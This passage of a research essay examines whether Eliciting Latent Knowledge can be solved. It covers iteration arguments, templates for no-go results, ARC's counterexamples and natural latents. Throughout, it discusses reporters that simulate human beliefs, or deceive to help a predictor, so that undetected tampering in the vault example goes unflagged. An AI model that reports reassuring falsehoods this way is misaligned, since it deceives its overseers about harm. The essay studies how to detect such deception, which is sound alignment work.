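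Flint and his co-authors leave "simple" undefined. If it means a very small function, an identifier has less to search through, but fewer predictors qualify. If it means any function a computer can calculate, more predictors qualify, but finding the right one may be hopeless. One reader objected that a strict limit could rule out the direct translator for a very large predictor. Flint replied that the condition was meant to make the identifier's task easier, so that they wouldn't be refuting an unreasonably hard version of the problem.

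### Enlarging the easy set

Suppose a reporter meets both requirements. It answers "yes" in some case outside the easy set, and because it never gives a wrong "yes", that answer must be correct. We can then use it as a label:

1. People label cases from the easy set.
2. We train a predictor that does useful computation relative to that set.
3. The identifier finds a reporter that meets both requirements.
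4. We add the new cases where the reporter answers "yes" to the easy set.
5. We go back to step 2 with the larger set.

We also keep all the earlier predictors and reporters, and combine them into a system that answers "yes" if any of its reporters does. None of them ever gives a wrong "yes", so the system doesn't either. Flint and his co-authors suggest getting predictors to learn different things by varying the sensors or the forecasting task, such as predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half.

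Suppose the vault has ten possible plans. The diamond is safe under plans 1 to 7 and gone under plans 8 to 10, but the owner can work this out only for plans 1, 2 and 8.

| Round | Easy set at the start | New reporter answers "yes" to | Plans added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4, 6, 7 | 6, 7 |

After three rounds, the combined system answers "yes" to plans 1 to 7 and "no" to the rest, so it is right about all ten.

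Flint and his co-authors claim that any system at a fixed point, meaning one that another round wouldn't change, answers every case correctly. They assume that we can always find a predictor that does useful computation relative to the current easy set, unless that set already contains every case. Their proof is that a system stops changing only when we can't find such a predictor, and by assumption this happens only when the easy set contains every case.

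The assumption needs a small correction to allow the search to fail whenever the easy set already contains every case whose true answer is "yes". This happens in the example, where the process stops while plans 9 and 10 are still outside the easy set. The diamond is gone under both, so a reporter that answered "yes" to either would be unsafe, and no predictor can do useful computation relative to this set. The conclusion still holds, because the system correctly answers "no" to every case outside the easy set.

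### Does the process ever finish?

Flint and his co-authors admit they haven't shown that the process reaches a fixed point. If the number of cases is finite, the process must reach a fixed point, because every round adds at least one case. If there are infinitely many cases, the process can make progress forever and still miss most of them.

One reader gave an example using the Hungarian essays. Suppose the easy set contains only essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. In each round, if an essay ends in a blank space, the improved system deletes the space and classifies what is left. Each round lets the system handle essays with one more space at the end, but no number of rounds would let it classify a 200,000-character essay that ends in a letter.

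Flint agreed, and suggested requiring each round to solve a fixed percentage of the remaining cases. If each round solved 10% of them, only about 0.5% would be left after 50 rounds. This would fix the convergence problem, but it is a much stronger requirement than solving one new case per round. An argument that no solution can meet it would not by itself rule out solutions that meet only the weaker requirement.

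### Where would the values come from?

ELK is meant to avoid having to teach an AI system human values. The owner asks factual questions about a plan, then uses her own values to decide whether to go ahead. So the labels are answers to questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" rather than "Is this a good plan?"

Flint and his co-authors argue that values come in anyway when we extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. For example, at a paragliding event Flint attended, it mattered for legal and practical reasons which pilots had a licence. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. The people at the event could reasonably fit this pilot into the existing categories in more than one way, and they had to choose one that suited their purposes.

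To extend every concept as we would want, a system would have to make such choices for us. Flint and his co-authors ask how it could learn to do this from a limited set of labels that were never about values. Having the system stop before the strange cases doesn't seem to help, because it would have to recognize when our concepts no longer served our purposes, and that also depends on what we value.

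When a reader suggested that the easy set might be enough to teach a system when to stop, Flint gave the example of a robot that operates on a pet dog. Suppose the robot's plan would turn the dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because its body would be incompatible with all the food on Earth. An owner who didn't know that molecules can have mirror-image forms might find nothing wrong even after an autopsy.

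Mirroring the dog would harm it, but mirroring the diamond would be harmless, and so would moving or rotating either one. Flint argues that a system can't learn from geometry which changes matter. We could add a rule against mirror images, but he expects we would then run into another example of the same kind.

The dog example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Flint grants that "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" is an ordinary question whose answer would show that the plan is bad. An honest reporter could answer it, so the danger is that nobody would think to ask. The labels may also contain some information about values. If people label dogs that can't keep food down as unhealthy, they reveal part of what they want from a healthy dog.

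Another reader made a similar point about the pilots. If everyone in the data is either both licensed and experienced or neither, a system might detect that these features always go together and refuse to answer when someone has only one of them. It would need some built-in preference for features like these over irrelevant ones, such as the pilots' names. Flint agreed that a system should refuse to answer in unfamiliar cases, but he thought the hard part was deciding which cases count as unfamiliar. A diamond in a new position also differs from everything in the data, and a reporter that refused to answer whenever the diamond moved would be useless.

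### The supply of predictors

Regardless of the argument about values, the fixed-point claim assumes that we can find a predictor that does useful computation for each easy set we reach on the way to the full set of cases. This assumption isn't part of ELK, which requires an identifier to find a suitable reporter when it gets such a predictor, not to ensure that such predictors exist. As one reader pointed out, the assumption gets stronger as the full set gets larger, so anyone who includes very strange cases already has good reason to doubt it.

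Suppose that in the vault with ten plans, no buildable predictor keeps track of what happens to the diamond under plans 6 and 7, and useful computation runs out after round 2. The process then stops with "yes" for plans 1 to 5 and "no" for the rest. The identifier satisfies the definition, yet the system has learned only three of the five new answers. So the suggestion by Flint and his co-authors that safe identifiers generalize "either not at all, or a lot" doesn't follow from the definition.

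They considered this possibility and thought it would be rather surprising. It would mean that no forecasting task, with any sensors, could force a predictor to learn what it takes to settle even one more case. But a theft that never affects any sensor would be a case that no forecasting task could force a predictor to learn to settle, because it can forecast accurately without tracking the theft. One reader expected any solution to ELK to extend the easy set to a natural limit and then stop, just as we can add whatever follows logically from what we already know and then go no further.

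The definition of useful computation also has a loophole. The trace includes the plan, so one function of the trace is "answer 'yes' to plan 6 and 'no' to everything else". At the start of round 3, this function meets both requirements, since the diamond is safe under plan 6 and the plan is outside the easy set. The function is also very short, so unless "simple" is strict enough to exclude it, every predictor counts as doing useful computation at that point, including one that stores only the camera reading and doesn't track where the diamond is. Demski's definition of L-knowledge has nearly the same loophole.

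This loophole makes the assumption about predictors easy to satisfy, but it makes the identifier's task impossible. Imagine a second vault where the diamond is gone under plans 6 and 7 but safe under plans 9 and 10. The other plans turn out as before, and the footage for plans 6, 7, 9 and 10 shows a diamond in both vaults. At the start of round 3, both vaults have the same labels and the same trace from a predictor that stores only the camera reading, so the identifier outputs the same reporter for both. To meet the generalization requirement, that reporter must answer "yes" to at least one of the four plans, and in one of the vaults that answer is wrong.

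This proves that no identifier can exist if the definition lets functions single out a plan, but it doesn't refute ELK. The argument works because the predictor doesn't know which plans are safe. If it did know, its traces would differ between the two vaults, and the identifier could output a different reporter for each.

A reader had suggested the same general approach of dropping the iteration and describing two settings with the same data but different true answers. Flint objected that this would also prove ordinary machine learning impossible. Labelled photos of cats and dogs are always consistent with some other distinction, yet classifiers learn the right one in practice. But an ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed never to give a wrong "yes". Flint and his co-authors make this distinction themselves when they explain why their argument doesn't threaten machine learning in general.

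### Can repetition add information?

Several readers objected that iteration can't produce information that wasn't in the original data. If the labels don't settle whether the diamond is safe under plan 6, adding a guess about plan 6 to the labels doesn't turn that guess into evidence. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion the labels support.

Flint agreed that no process could do better than an ideal reasoner. He also shared the intuition that iteration can't work, which he said was the main motivation for the argument. He reasoned that if solving ELK would make iteration work, perhaps there is no solution. But he didn't think the readers' objection completed the proof. The rounds of iteration might be steps in a long calculation of what the labels already imply, just as long division adds no information to the two numbers you start with. To get a contradiction, someone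 would have to show that the labels don't imply that much.

An argument that counts only the information in the labels is also incomplete, because a predictor learns from large amounts of unlabelled footage and each round can bring in new sensors.

### When small errors add up

The safety requirement allows no errors, but a real reporter would probably make some. One reader calculated the effect of one error per 1,024 new cases. Suppose the vault has 20 on/off actuators, which gives 2^20 (about a million) combinations. Half of these are safe, and we know 20 of the safe ones at the start. If each round adds one case, we need more than 524,000 new labels, and about 512 of them will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting every label right is less than 1 in 10^222.

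With 500 actuators, the process would need about 2^499 rounds, far more than the number of operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Flint didn't consider this a serious problem, because an argument about what is possible in principle doesn't depend on how long it takes. But he accepted that requiring perfect safety was unreasonable and that the requirement would have to be weaker.

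He suggested starting with reporters that are 99% reliable, training several of them, and accepting a new label only if they all answer "yes". If two reporters are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But a reader replied that any number of reporters can be 99% reliable and all be wrong in the same 1% of cases, so combining them gains nothing.

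Flint proposed giving each reporter a different kind of sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or a laser scanner. The reader answered that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, since the same laws of physics govern both. The reporters are also likely to share the kind of error that matters most in ELK, because tampering that no human could detect will fool every human simulator, whichever sensors it uses.

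Another reader suggested treating the system's own answers as less certain than the human labels. Suppose each round is 99% reliable if all the earlier labels are correct. The chance that everything is still correct is about 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. An owner who wants at least 90% confidence would stop after ten rounds. This reason for stopping doesn't depend on human values, and the system never has to answer every case.

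### Cases with no clear answer

Flint told one sceptical reader that a critic has to reject one of three claims: that there are true answers, that the system can keep extending the easy set, or that the system stays safe as it does so. He thought rejecting any of them would make it hard to believe identifiers are possible.

The reader responded by questioning whether every case needs a true answer. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some of the clear but difficult ones, and say "ambiguous" for the rest. A system searching for plans could then look for one where the diamond is unambiguously safe, and ignore strange cases like the diamond ground to dust.

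This proposal gives up the idea that the system will eventually answer every case, but identifiers could still exist even if it doesn't. Even without a third answer, the original definition lets a reporter answer "no" in every unclear case. The reporter has to answer "yes" in only one new case, which can be a clear one.

The fixed-point claim is also in tension with the argument about values. Flint and his co-authors define the full set of cases so that the question has an objective answer in each, and they allow us to leave out any case where it doesn't. ARC likewise limits ELK to "straightforward" questions. But as another reader pointed out, the argument about values relies on cases where the question's meaning is unclear.

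If we leave out the unclear cases, the system at the fixed point answers only questions that already have definite answers. That would be very impressive, but the system wouldn't have to decide what we ought to mean by our words. For instance, it could report that the foreign pilot has no local licence without deciding whether the pilot should be allowed to fly. If we include the unclear cases, the condition that the system "never answers 'yes' when the true answer is 'no'" has no definite meaning in them, and the fixed-point proof no longer applies.

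Flint and his co-authors also tried to find a formal contradiction using the work of David Wolpert, a physicist who studies the limits of what a device can infer about a universe that contains it. Wolpert proved that such a device can't infer the opposite of its own output, and that two such devices can't each infer the other. Flint and his co-authors thought they could probably construct a conflict with these results. But the conflict would concern only questions that refer to the device answering them, which the vault's owner doesn't need to ask.

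The iteration argument shows that a perfectly safe identifier could use its own answers as training data, and that its progress would then depend on which predictors we could find. A proof against ELK would also have to show that a solution to ELK guarantees a useful new predictor for every easy set that still leaves out a true "yes", and then derive a contradiction from a system that answers every clear question correctly. The guarantee looks especially hard to defend, because a method could solve ELK for every predictor anyone ever builds even if none of those predictors knew about some thefts.

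## What would a no-go result have to state, and what would it rule out?

None of the arguments so far proves that every patch must fail. Such a proof would be a no-go result, meaning a proof that no method in a stated class can solve a stated problem. For ELK it could take this form:

> For every training method T in class C that stays within the budget, there is a predictor M that knows the answer to the question, but the reporter that T produces for M is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases outside the easy set.

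"Wrong" here means that the reporter's answer differs from the one M knows. Anyone who claims that ELK is impossible has to specify the class, the budget, what it means to know something, and ε. It is easy to choose these so that the claim is trivially true or obviously false.

### Why each part is needed

A no-go result has to specify what information the methods it covers may use, because a method with access to the truth in every case would succeed. In ELK, methods may use labels from the easy set and, in most proposals, whatever they can read from the predictor.

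It should also be hard to produce a method outside the class by combining methods within it. Suppose a builder has one method that works when the predictor stores the diamond's location in register A, and another that works when it uses register B. She can combine them into a third method that inspects the predictor and picks which of the two to use. If the class contains only the first two, the result doesn't cover the third, even though it is an obvious next step.

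The computation budget has to scale with the predictor. If every method gets a million steps, a breaker can win with a predictor that has a billion parts, because no method would have time to read it. Nobody would give up on ELK for that reason. A limit such as "twice the computation used to train the predictor" avoids the problem.

Without the condition that M knows the answer, the camera-only predictor would make the statement true. A loose definition of knowledge is almost as bad. If a predictor knows whatever someone could in principle calculate from its state, one that copies an encrypted message knows the message's contents, and the breaker can win by using any good cipher. But if a predictor knows only what an efficient method could extract from it, the statement is false by definition. A convincing result needs a definition between these two that builders would accept before seeing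 the proof.

The fraction ε matters because a method might make so few mistakes that nearly everyone would accept it. But a low error rate can be misleading when an AI system is searching for plans. Suppose the reporter would give falsely reassuring answers about 100 plans out of a million. A random plan has a one in 10,000 chance of being one of them, but a system that searches for plans with perfect footage and reassuring answers could easily end up with one. A no-go result also has to specify how likely each case is, because the human simulator's error rate rises with the share of cases that are hidden thefts.

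A no-go result has to count wrong "no" answers as failures too. Otherwise a reporter that always answers "no" would refute every such result, even though it would be useless to the vault's owner.

### The order of "every" and "some"

Under the template, each method has some predictor that defeats it, though the predictor may differ from method to method. Similarly, if a burglar has 100 attempts to open a safe with a four-digit code, any list of 100 codes leaves some code out, but no single code is missing from every list.

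Similarly, "one predictor defeats every method" is false if that predictor has a translator within the budget, because one possible method is to ignore the training data and output that translator. A claim about every method has to cover this one, even though nobody could write it without already having the translator and it would be useless for most other predictors. The claim is false even if the translator is extremely hard to find, because this method has it built in. A predictor could defeat every method only if it had no translator within the budget, and nobody has described such a predictor that clearly knows the answer.

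The patching cycle applies the template to one method at a time. Some proposals in the 2022 contest let the reporter see only a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations for each question. The Alignment Research Center responded by describing a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A fact's position on the list depends on what the predictor detected first, so no fixed set of activations reliably contains it. Other proposals let the reporter choose which activations to read but penalized it for reading too many. These fail on a predictor where, in some cases, working out what a human will believe takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

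Even if many methods fail like this, the next one might not. A proof would give a rule for constructing, for any method in the class, a predictor that defeats it.

Gao's argument contains such a rule for methods that ignore the predictor. The breaker looks at which reporter the method chooses, then picks whichever of the two register predictors makes that reporter wrong. Only two situations lie outside the easy set, and in each of the two register states they produce, the right answer for predictor 1 is the wrong answer for predictor 2. Any reporter therefore makes exactly two errors across the two predictors, so with at least one predictor it is wrong in at least half of the situations outside the easy set. If those situations are equally likely, the template holds for any ε below 1/2.

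The breaker could also choose between the two predictors by tossing a coin. Every method that ignores the predictor then gets half of these situations wrong on average, so the same random test works against all of them. Similarly, in cryptography, a randomly chosen key can be hard for every efficient program to guess, even though for any particular key there is a program that has it built in.

### How the existing arguments fit the template

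| Argument | Methods covered | Budget | Does the predictor know? | Errors outside the easy set | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistence | All | No limit needed | No, if its state doesn't settle the answer | None that count as dishonest | A predictor that knows |
| Cost | All within the budget | Similar to the cost of training the predictor | Depends on a disputed definition | No figure | A predictor whose translator costs too much |
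| Selection | Those that ignore the predictor | No limit needed | Yes, it stores the answer in a register | At least half in the register example | Methods that use the predictor |
| Iteration | All automated ontology identifiers | None stated | It does "useful computation", but "simple" is undefined | One wrong "yes", or no new "yes" | A contradiction |
| 2026 theorem | Strategies indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training | None stated | Yes, the agent has an accurate model of the world | Very low score in at least one distribution | Methods that aren't indifferent, and proof that the bad outcome happens |

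Only the selection argument fills every blank in the template, but only for a narrow class. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues has a precise class and a complete setting, but it shows only that training "may" produce an agent that is wrong, while the template requires that the reporter "is wrong". To meet the template as written, someone would have to specify the training algorithm and show which agent it outputs.

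The cost argument is the most ambitious because it would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but it is also the furthest from a proof.

### What each kind of result would rule out

Gao's argument already rules out penalties that depend only on the reporter, but it leaves those that use the predictor's internal workings.

A result about behavioural feedback would rule out more. If someone extended the 2026 theorem to every method that trains only on ratings of the agent's answers, even if its developers know which agents their networks favour, the result would cover attempts to fix the problem with better evaluators. For example, several contest proposals trained a reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than the last one in the series, who would still miss some tampering.

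A builder can number the evaluators, train the reporter to predict the judgement of the evaluator with a given number, and then ask for the judgement of evaluator one billion. ARC expected such a reporter to model how people had produced the training data, and to behave badly when given a number that this process could never have produced. With a general theorem, nobody would need to refute each of these variations separately, but the theorem would not rule out methods that look inside the system.

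The strongest result would cover all efficient methods, including those that can inspect the whole predictor. The breaker could then no longer object that the method lacked information about the predictor. If the predictor, together with what we know about its inputs and outputs, doesn't determine which reporter is honest, it is unclear in what sense the predictor knows the answer. If it does, the only remaining obstacle is the computation needed to identify that reporter.

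Nobody knows how to prove that kind of obstacle outright for all efficient programs. The best-known open question of this kind is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time if given the right evidence, such as a filled-in sudoku grid.

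If P equals NP and we could recognize a short, fast translator in polynomial time, we could also find one in polynomial time. A proof that no polynomial-time method can find a translator we could recognize this way would therefore also prove that P and NP are different, which mathematicians have been trying to do for decades. A no-go result for all efficient methods would probably have to start from a hardness assumption, for example that no efficient program can break a certain cipher.

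ARC's contest results contain a small example of this kind of reasoning. Some proposals relied on detecting human simulators by checking how easily one could adapt a reporter to predict other human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator so well obfuscated that nobody could feasibly adapt it. ARC noted that many people think very strong obfuscation is possible, and that weaker forms would be enough to defeat these proposals. A no-go result for all efficient methods would need to show that a predictor's knowledge can be hidden in a similar way.

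Even this result would allow methods with a larger budget or an error rate below ε. If it proved that every efficient method is wrong in at least one case per million, an owner who considers only a few dozen plans might accept that. The result also wouldn't rule out changing which predictor we get.

### Training the two models together

The template lets the breaker supply a finished predictor. But some methods train the predictor and the reporter together, so the method influences which predictor training produces. Against these methods, the breaker has to choose the world and the training data instead, and show that every predictor that forecasts well enough within the budget leads to a bad reporter. Otherwise, a method could avoid a predictor that leads to a bad reporter by producing another that forecasts just as well.

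One prize-winning proposal is to train a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each later predictor is slightly different from the one before, it may be easier to update the translator than to replace it with a human simulator.

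ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might start by reasoning about single cells, then add a separate model of moving objects and average the two forecasts. Suppose a translator for the new model takes 5,000 bits to describe and a human simulator takes 1,000. The translator still takes all 5,000 bits even if the new model has only 1% of the weight in the forecast, so adding the human simulator is the smaller change. The result could be a reporter that translates some facts and simulates the human for others.

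This counterexample depends on how predictors improve. A builder could hope that there are useful intermediate steps between the two models, or that the predictor has its own internal way of translating between them. ARC assumed that the predictor would perform better if it used the bits needed for translation to improve the new model instead.

Another proposal has the predictor outsource some of its reasoning to a second AI system that reasons as a human would. The reporter describes the situation to this system in human terms, and the predictor uses the system's conclusions. An honest description could save the predictor some work. But if the reporter only simulates what a human would believe, it has already done the second system's reasoning, so the predictor gains nothing.

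But ARC pointed out that a dishonest reporter might save it more. The reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer in the corner is running a calculation that the predictor needs, and the result determines what happens next. The second system would then do the calculation to work out what happens in the room.

In both cases, ARC had to give a hypothetical account of what would help the predictor forecast well. A no-go result for joint training would have to prove that something like this happens for every method in the class.

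### Restricting the predictors

A builder could also accept that some possible predictors defeat every method, and try to ensure that training never produces them. The breaker would then need a counterexample among the predictors that training could still produce.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee that a translation exists. They consider two agents, each with a model that explains the same observations using its own hidden variables. If the vault's owner is one agent and the predictor is the other, we want the predictor's variables to determine the owner's. There are three conditions:

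- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each model, the hidden variables account for everything the two observations have in common. Once you know those variables, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the owner's variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. You can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no information about a distant one.

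If the owner's variable is a natural latent, then the variables of any predictor that satisfies agreement and mediation determine it, however strange those variables are. This is because X₁ and X₂ each reveal the owner's variable, which makes it part of what they have in common, and the predictor's variables account for everything they have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that under agreement and mediation, only redundancy guarantees a translation from every such predictor. A predictor could use X₁ as its only hidden variable, since learning X₁ again tells you nothing new about X₂. So if the owner's variable is always recoverable, it must be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

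The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch was mostly heads or mostly tails. Another model of the coin might store only its exact bias. The two batches usually have the same majority, unless the bias is very close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's majority.

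Averages like these can hide the cases that matter for ELK. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras in the vault, and suppose that in one of every 1,000 cases where both show a diamond, a thief has fooled both cameras. Given either camera's footage, the average uncertainty about whether the diamond is there is at most about 0.011 bits. The theorem allows twice that error in the translation. A predictor that stores only the first camera's footage stays within this limit, even though its state doesn't distinguish a hidden theft from a safe diamond.

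The builder can do better by choosing different observations, such as the weight on the pedestal and what a visitor would find there. If either would reveal the truth, and the predictor models both, the predictor's variables determine whether the diamond is there, even if nobody checks. This doesn't help with tampering that would fool every measurement the owner could think of.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each reveal some common fact with certainty and have nothing else in common. The theorem guarantees that a function from the predictor's variables to the owner's exists, but it doesn't limit how much computation that function takes or provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents. So restricting the predictors this way helps against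 the nonexistence argument, but not against the arguments about computation and selection.

### A precedent from complexity theory

A no-go result can rule out a class of approaches and still leave the original question open. Baker, Gill and Solovay's *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975) did this for P and NP. They considered programs that can use an oracle, a black box that instantly determines whether a string of 0s and 1s belongs to some set. P and NP are the same with some oracles and different with others.

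Many standard proof techniques still work when every program has access to the same oracle. If a proof using only these techniques showed that P and NP are different, it would also apply to the first oracle, where they are the same, and if it showed that they are the same, it would also apply to the second, where they are different. So no proof that uses only such techniques can settle the question.

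To build the second oracle, Baker and colleagues used the kind of rule that a no-go result for ELK would need. The problem is to determine whether the oracle's set contains any string of length n. This is in NP, because anyone given such a string can check it with one query. They went through all the polynomial-time programs that might solve the problem without being given a string. For each program, they picked an n so large that the program couldn't query every string of that length, then ran it with the oracle answering "no" to each query about a string of that length. If the program answered that the set contained no such string, they added one it hadn't queried to the set. If it answered that there was one, they added nothing.

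Either way, the program was wrong. A program that takes n³ steps can ask about at most 8,000 of the 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20, which leaves more than a million unchecked.

Baker and colleagues suggested that studying specific, natural problems had a better chance of separating P from NP than more general constructions. They did not conclude that the question was unanswerable. Researchers later found proofs in complexity theory that get past the oracle barrier. But Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, note that several of these results are still subject to a newer barrier, which Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proposed in 2008. Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

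The two register predictors play a similar role to the two oracles. They rule out methods that ignore the predictor, but they don't settle whether ELK is possible.

An argument that ELK is impossible even for methods that read a predictor's internal state has to include some assumption about what that state contains. Suppose the argument used only facts about how the predictor behaves. It would then apply equally to a predictor that behaves the same way but keeps the answer in a clearly labelled register. A method that looks for such a label would succeed on that predictor, so the argument must be wrong.

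## Why have informal impossibility claims not stopped the patching?

People working on ELK have heard several arguments that it can't be done, and most have carried on. When Demski argued in March 2022 that arbitrarily complex translators would make the problem intractable, Christiano replied in the comments that he knew of no case that seemed impossible. He added that impossibility arguments about ELK very often rely on "murky cases", where it isn't clear whether the model knows the answer.

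Nobody has defined "knows" precisely, which causes more trouble for someone arguing that ELK is impossible than for someone breaking a single proposal. The breaker can choose a predictor that obviously knows the answer. To defeat the continuity penalty, for example, ARC described a predictor that stores a sentence about where the diamond is.

An impossibility argument requires a predictor whose knowledge no method can extract. But if a fact is hidden that well, as in a cipher, it is doubtful that the predictor knows it. The argument also has to cover methods nobody has proposed yet, whereas a breaker who defeats a penalty on length doesn't have to consider any other penalty.

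Christiano expected that people would have to argue about borderline cases of knowledge once they had solutions that worked in every obvious case. He thought the progress needed to get that far would probably resolve most of the ambiguity. Builders can therefore put off defining knowledge, but anyone who claims that ELK is impossible needs a definition now. Demski preferred to start with the definition because he thought a good one might lead fairly easily to a solution, and Christiano agreed that this was possible.

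### Asking for an example

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group, made a broader case for pessimism, suggesting that as an AI system's abilities grew, its concepts might rapidly become uninterpretable to the reporter. Christiano answered that this seemed to amount to saying that ELK might not be solvable. He wanted Soares to describe what the system would be computing, so they could ask why that computation kept matching reality in unfamiliar situations and whether the reporter would keep matching it too. When Christiano tried this with the examples he could think of, he found no serious obstacle.

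One possible response is that any example a human can describe is too easy, because the danger comes from reasoning that humans don't understand. Christiano answered that people discovered, partly by luck, some facts about how to reason well. We can imagine that nobody had discovered them, give the AI system a way of thinking that depends on them, and check whether a proposed method would still work.

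A critic in the same discussion thought Christiano was ignoring useful evidence. The critic argued that if similar difficulties keep appearing in different proposals, that is a reason for pessimism even before anyone can state the difficulty exactly. The critic compared Christiano's attitude to saying we have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large trial is complete.

Christiano replied that he wanted examples of the difficulty and an explanation of how it made particular approaches fail, not a formal statement. He would have taken Soares's argument more seriously if it had come from studying many plausible approaches and finding what their failures had in common. But he thought existing approaches failed for more basic reasons.

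The critic is right that an argument too vague to settle a question can still be evidence. But Soares's argument doesn't show where in a particular method the failure occurs, so it is hard to tell which methods it counts against, and a builder learns little from it about what to do next.

### How much do repeated failures count?

After the 2022 contest, one of ARC's researchers put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, lower than the 50% Christiano had given before the contest. Both were rough guesses. The researcher thought about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't revealed anything like a core obstruction.

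A fall of about this size is reasonable. Suppose you start out 50% confident that a solution exists, and think that if it does, each new family of methods has a 5% chance of containing it. Your confidence should drop to about 37% after ten families fail, and to about 7% after fifty. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how failures can add up to strong evidence without a proof.

The number of failed proposals overstates that evidence, though. ARC said most contest entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that the entries were more similar to each other than it had expected. If 20 proposals are variations on one idea and a single counterexample defeats them all, they are closer to one failure than to 20.

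The same researcher said ARC might relax the problem if it found a counterexample that seemed to give a fundamental reason why the original problem couldn't be solved. Otherwise, ARC would probably keep going until someone showed that its core intuitions were wrong, or until it had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

Continuing to patch seems a reasonable response to the arguments made so far. None of them describes a predictor that clearly knows something no practical method could elicit, and abandoning the problem too early might mean missing a solution. Christiano also told Demski that if someone found an impossible case, he would want to refine the problem statement rather than quietly narrow it to "solve ELK in all the cases where it's possibly possible", which nobody could ever show to be unsolvable.

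A less charitable reading is that ARC has made it very hard to show that ELK can't be solved. ARC decides which counterexamples are fundamental, and it didn't say how long "a long time" is. Suppose someone proved that no efficient method can elicit facts from predictors that store them in a certain scrambled form. ARC could restate ELK to exclude those predictors and keep searching.

Whether restating the problem would be an evasion depends on which predictors the restatement excluded. A solution to the restated problem would still protect the vault's owner if training would never produce those predictors. But if ordinary training often produced them, the solution would leave her exposed, and the critics would have been right about what matters to her. So a restatement should come with a reason to think that the excluded predictors won't appear. ARC's willingness to restate the problem isn't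 a fault in itself, but without a clearer stopping rule, outsiders can't tell how much failure would change ARC's mind.

### Is ELK like learning without a free lunch?

Some impossibility theorems have almost no effect on practice. In an online discussion of ontology identification, one commenter gave the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning as an example. These show that if you average over every possible way of labelling the data, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases.

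Suppose you have ten photos, each of a cat or a dog, and you know the labels of the first eight. There are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever you guess, you get one of the two right on average across those four. Image classifiers still work, because real photos aren't labelled at random.

The commenter also mentioned NP-hard problems, many of which are easy in typical cases, and Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem implies, for example, that no program can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7, but people routinely check particular programs for such behavior. The commenter suspected that ontology identification might be similar, in that any successful AI system would have to get around the problem, but thinking about it directly might be useless.

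The person who had raised the topic replied that this could be right, and that simply training a reporter on human labels might produce the direct translator. But researchers don't worry much about the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen machine learning generalize well in a huge number of cases. They don't have that kind of evidence for ontology identification, so it would be "very scary" to rely on it working by default.

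In a world where the labels were random, a predictor couldn't learn to forecast the footage either, so it would have no latent knowledge to elicit. ELK applies only when the world is regular enough for the predictor to have learned something. A sceptic therefore can't show that ELK is unsolvable by imagining a world in which all learning fails.

The regularities that make the predictor accurate may not help the reporter. Even during a hidden theft, the predictor's forecasts can be checked against the camera footage, but there is no similar way to check the reporter's answer about the diamond. So the success of ordinary machine learning is good evidence that predictors will work, but much weaker evidence that reporters will.

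### What if ELK really is impossible in general?

Gao argued that methods ignoring the predictor can't work in general, then offered two ideas for how ELK might be solved in practice if it were impossible in the worst case.

One possibility was that real AI systems would use concepts close enough to ours to keep translation simple. Language models may well pick up human concepts because they learn from human writing. Gao had once been more optimistic about this, but came to think that a system with unlimited resources would do better to simulate something like every molecule of air than to use human concepts. AI systems' concepts might therefore become more human as the systems improve, then less so beyond some point.

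The key question is whether systems powerful enough to be dangerous would still have concepts that match human ones. Gao thought this was worth testing, but he worried that people would read too much into the results. Even if concepts had become more human-like with every increase in size so far, the trend could reverse before systems became dangerous.

Gao's other idea was to get better at science. If there is no hard limit on what people can work out, and doing so doesn't take many more resources than training a predictor, then humans could learn for themselves what the predictor knows. Gao pointed out that this would remove most of the reason for doing ELK. A reporter would then only save effort, as a model that predicts human ratings saves asking a person every time. He wasn't very optimistic about existing proposals for scaling up science, but said he hadn't thought about them much.

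Both ideas give up the worst-case guarantee. They also show why an impossibility proof might change researchers' plans without ending their work. Researchers would learn from the proof that they had to rely on some assumption about real AI systems, and they could then try to find out whether that assumption was true.

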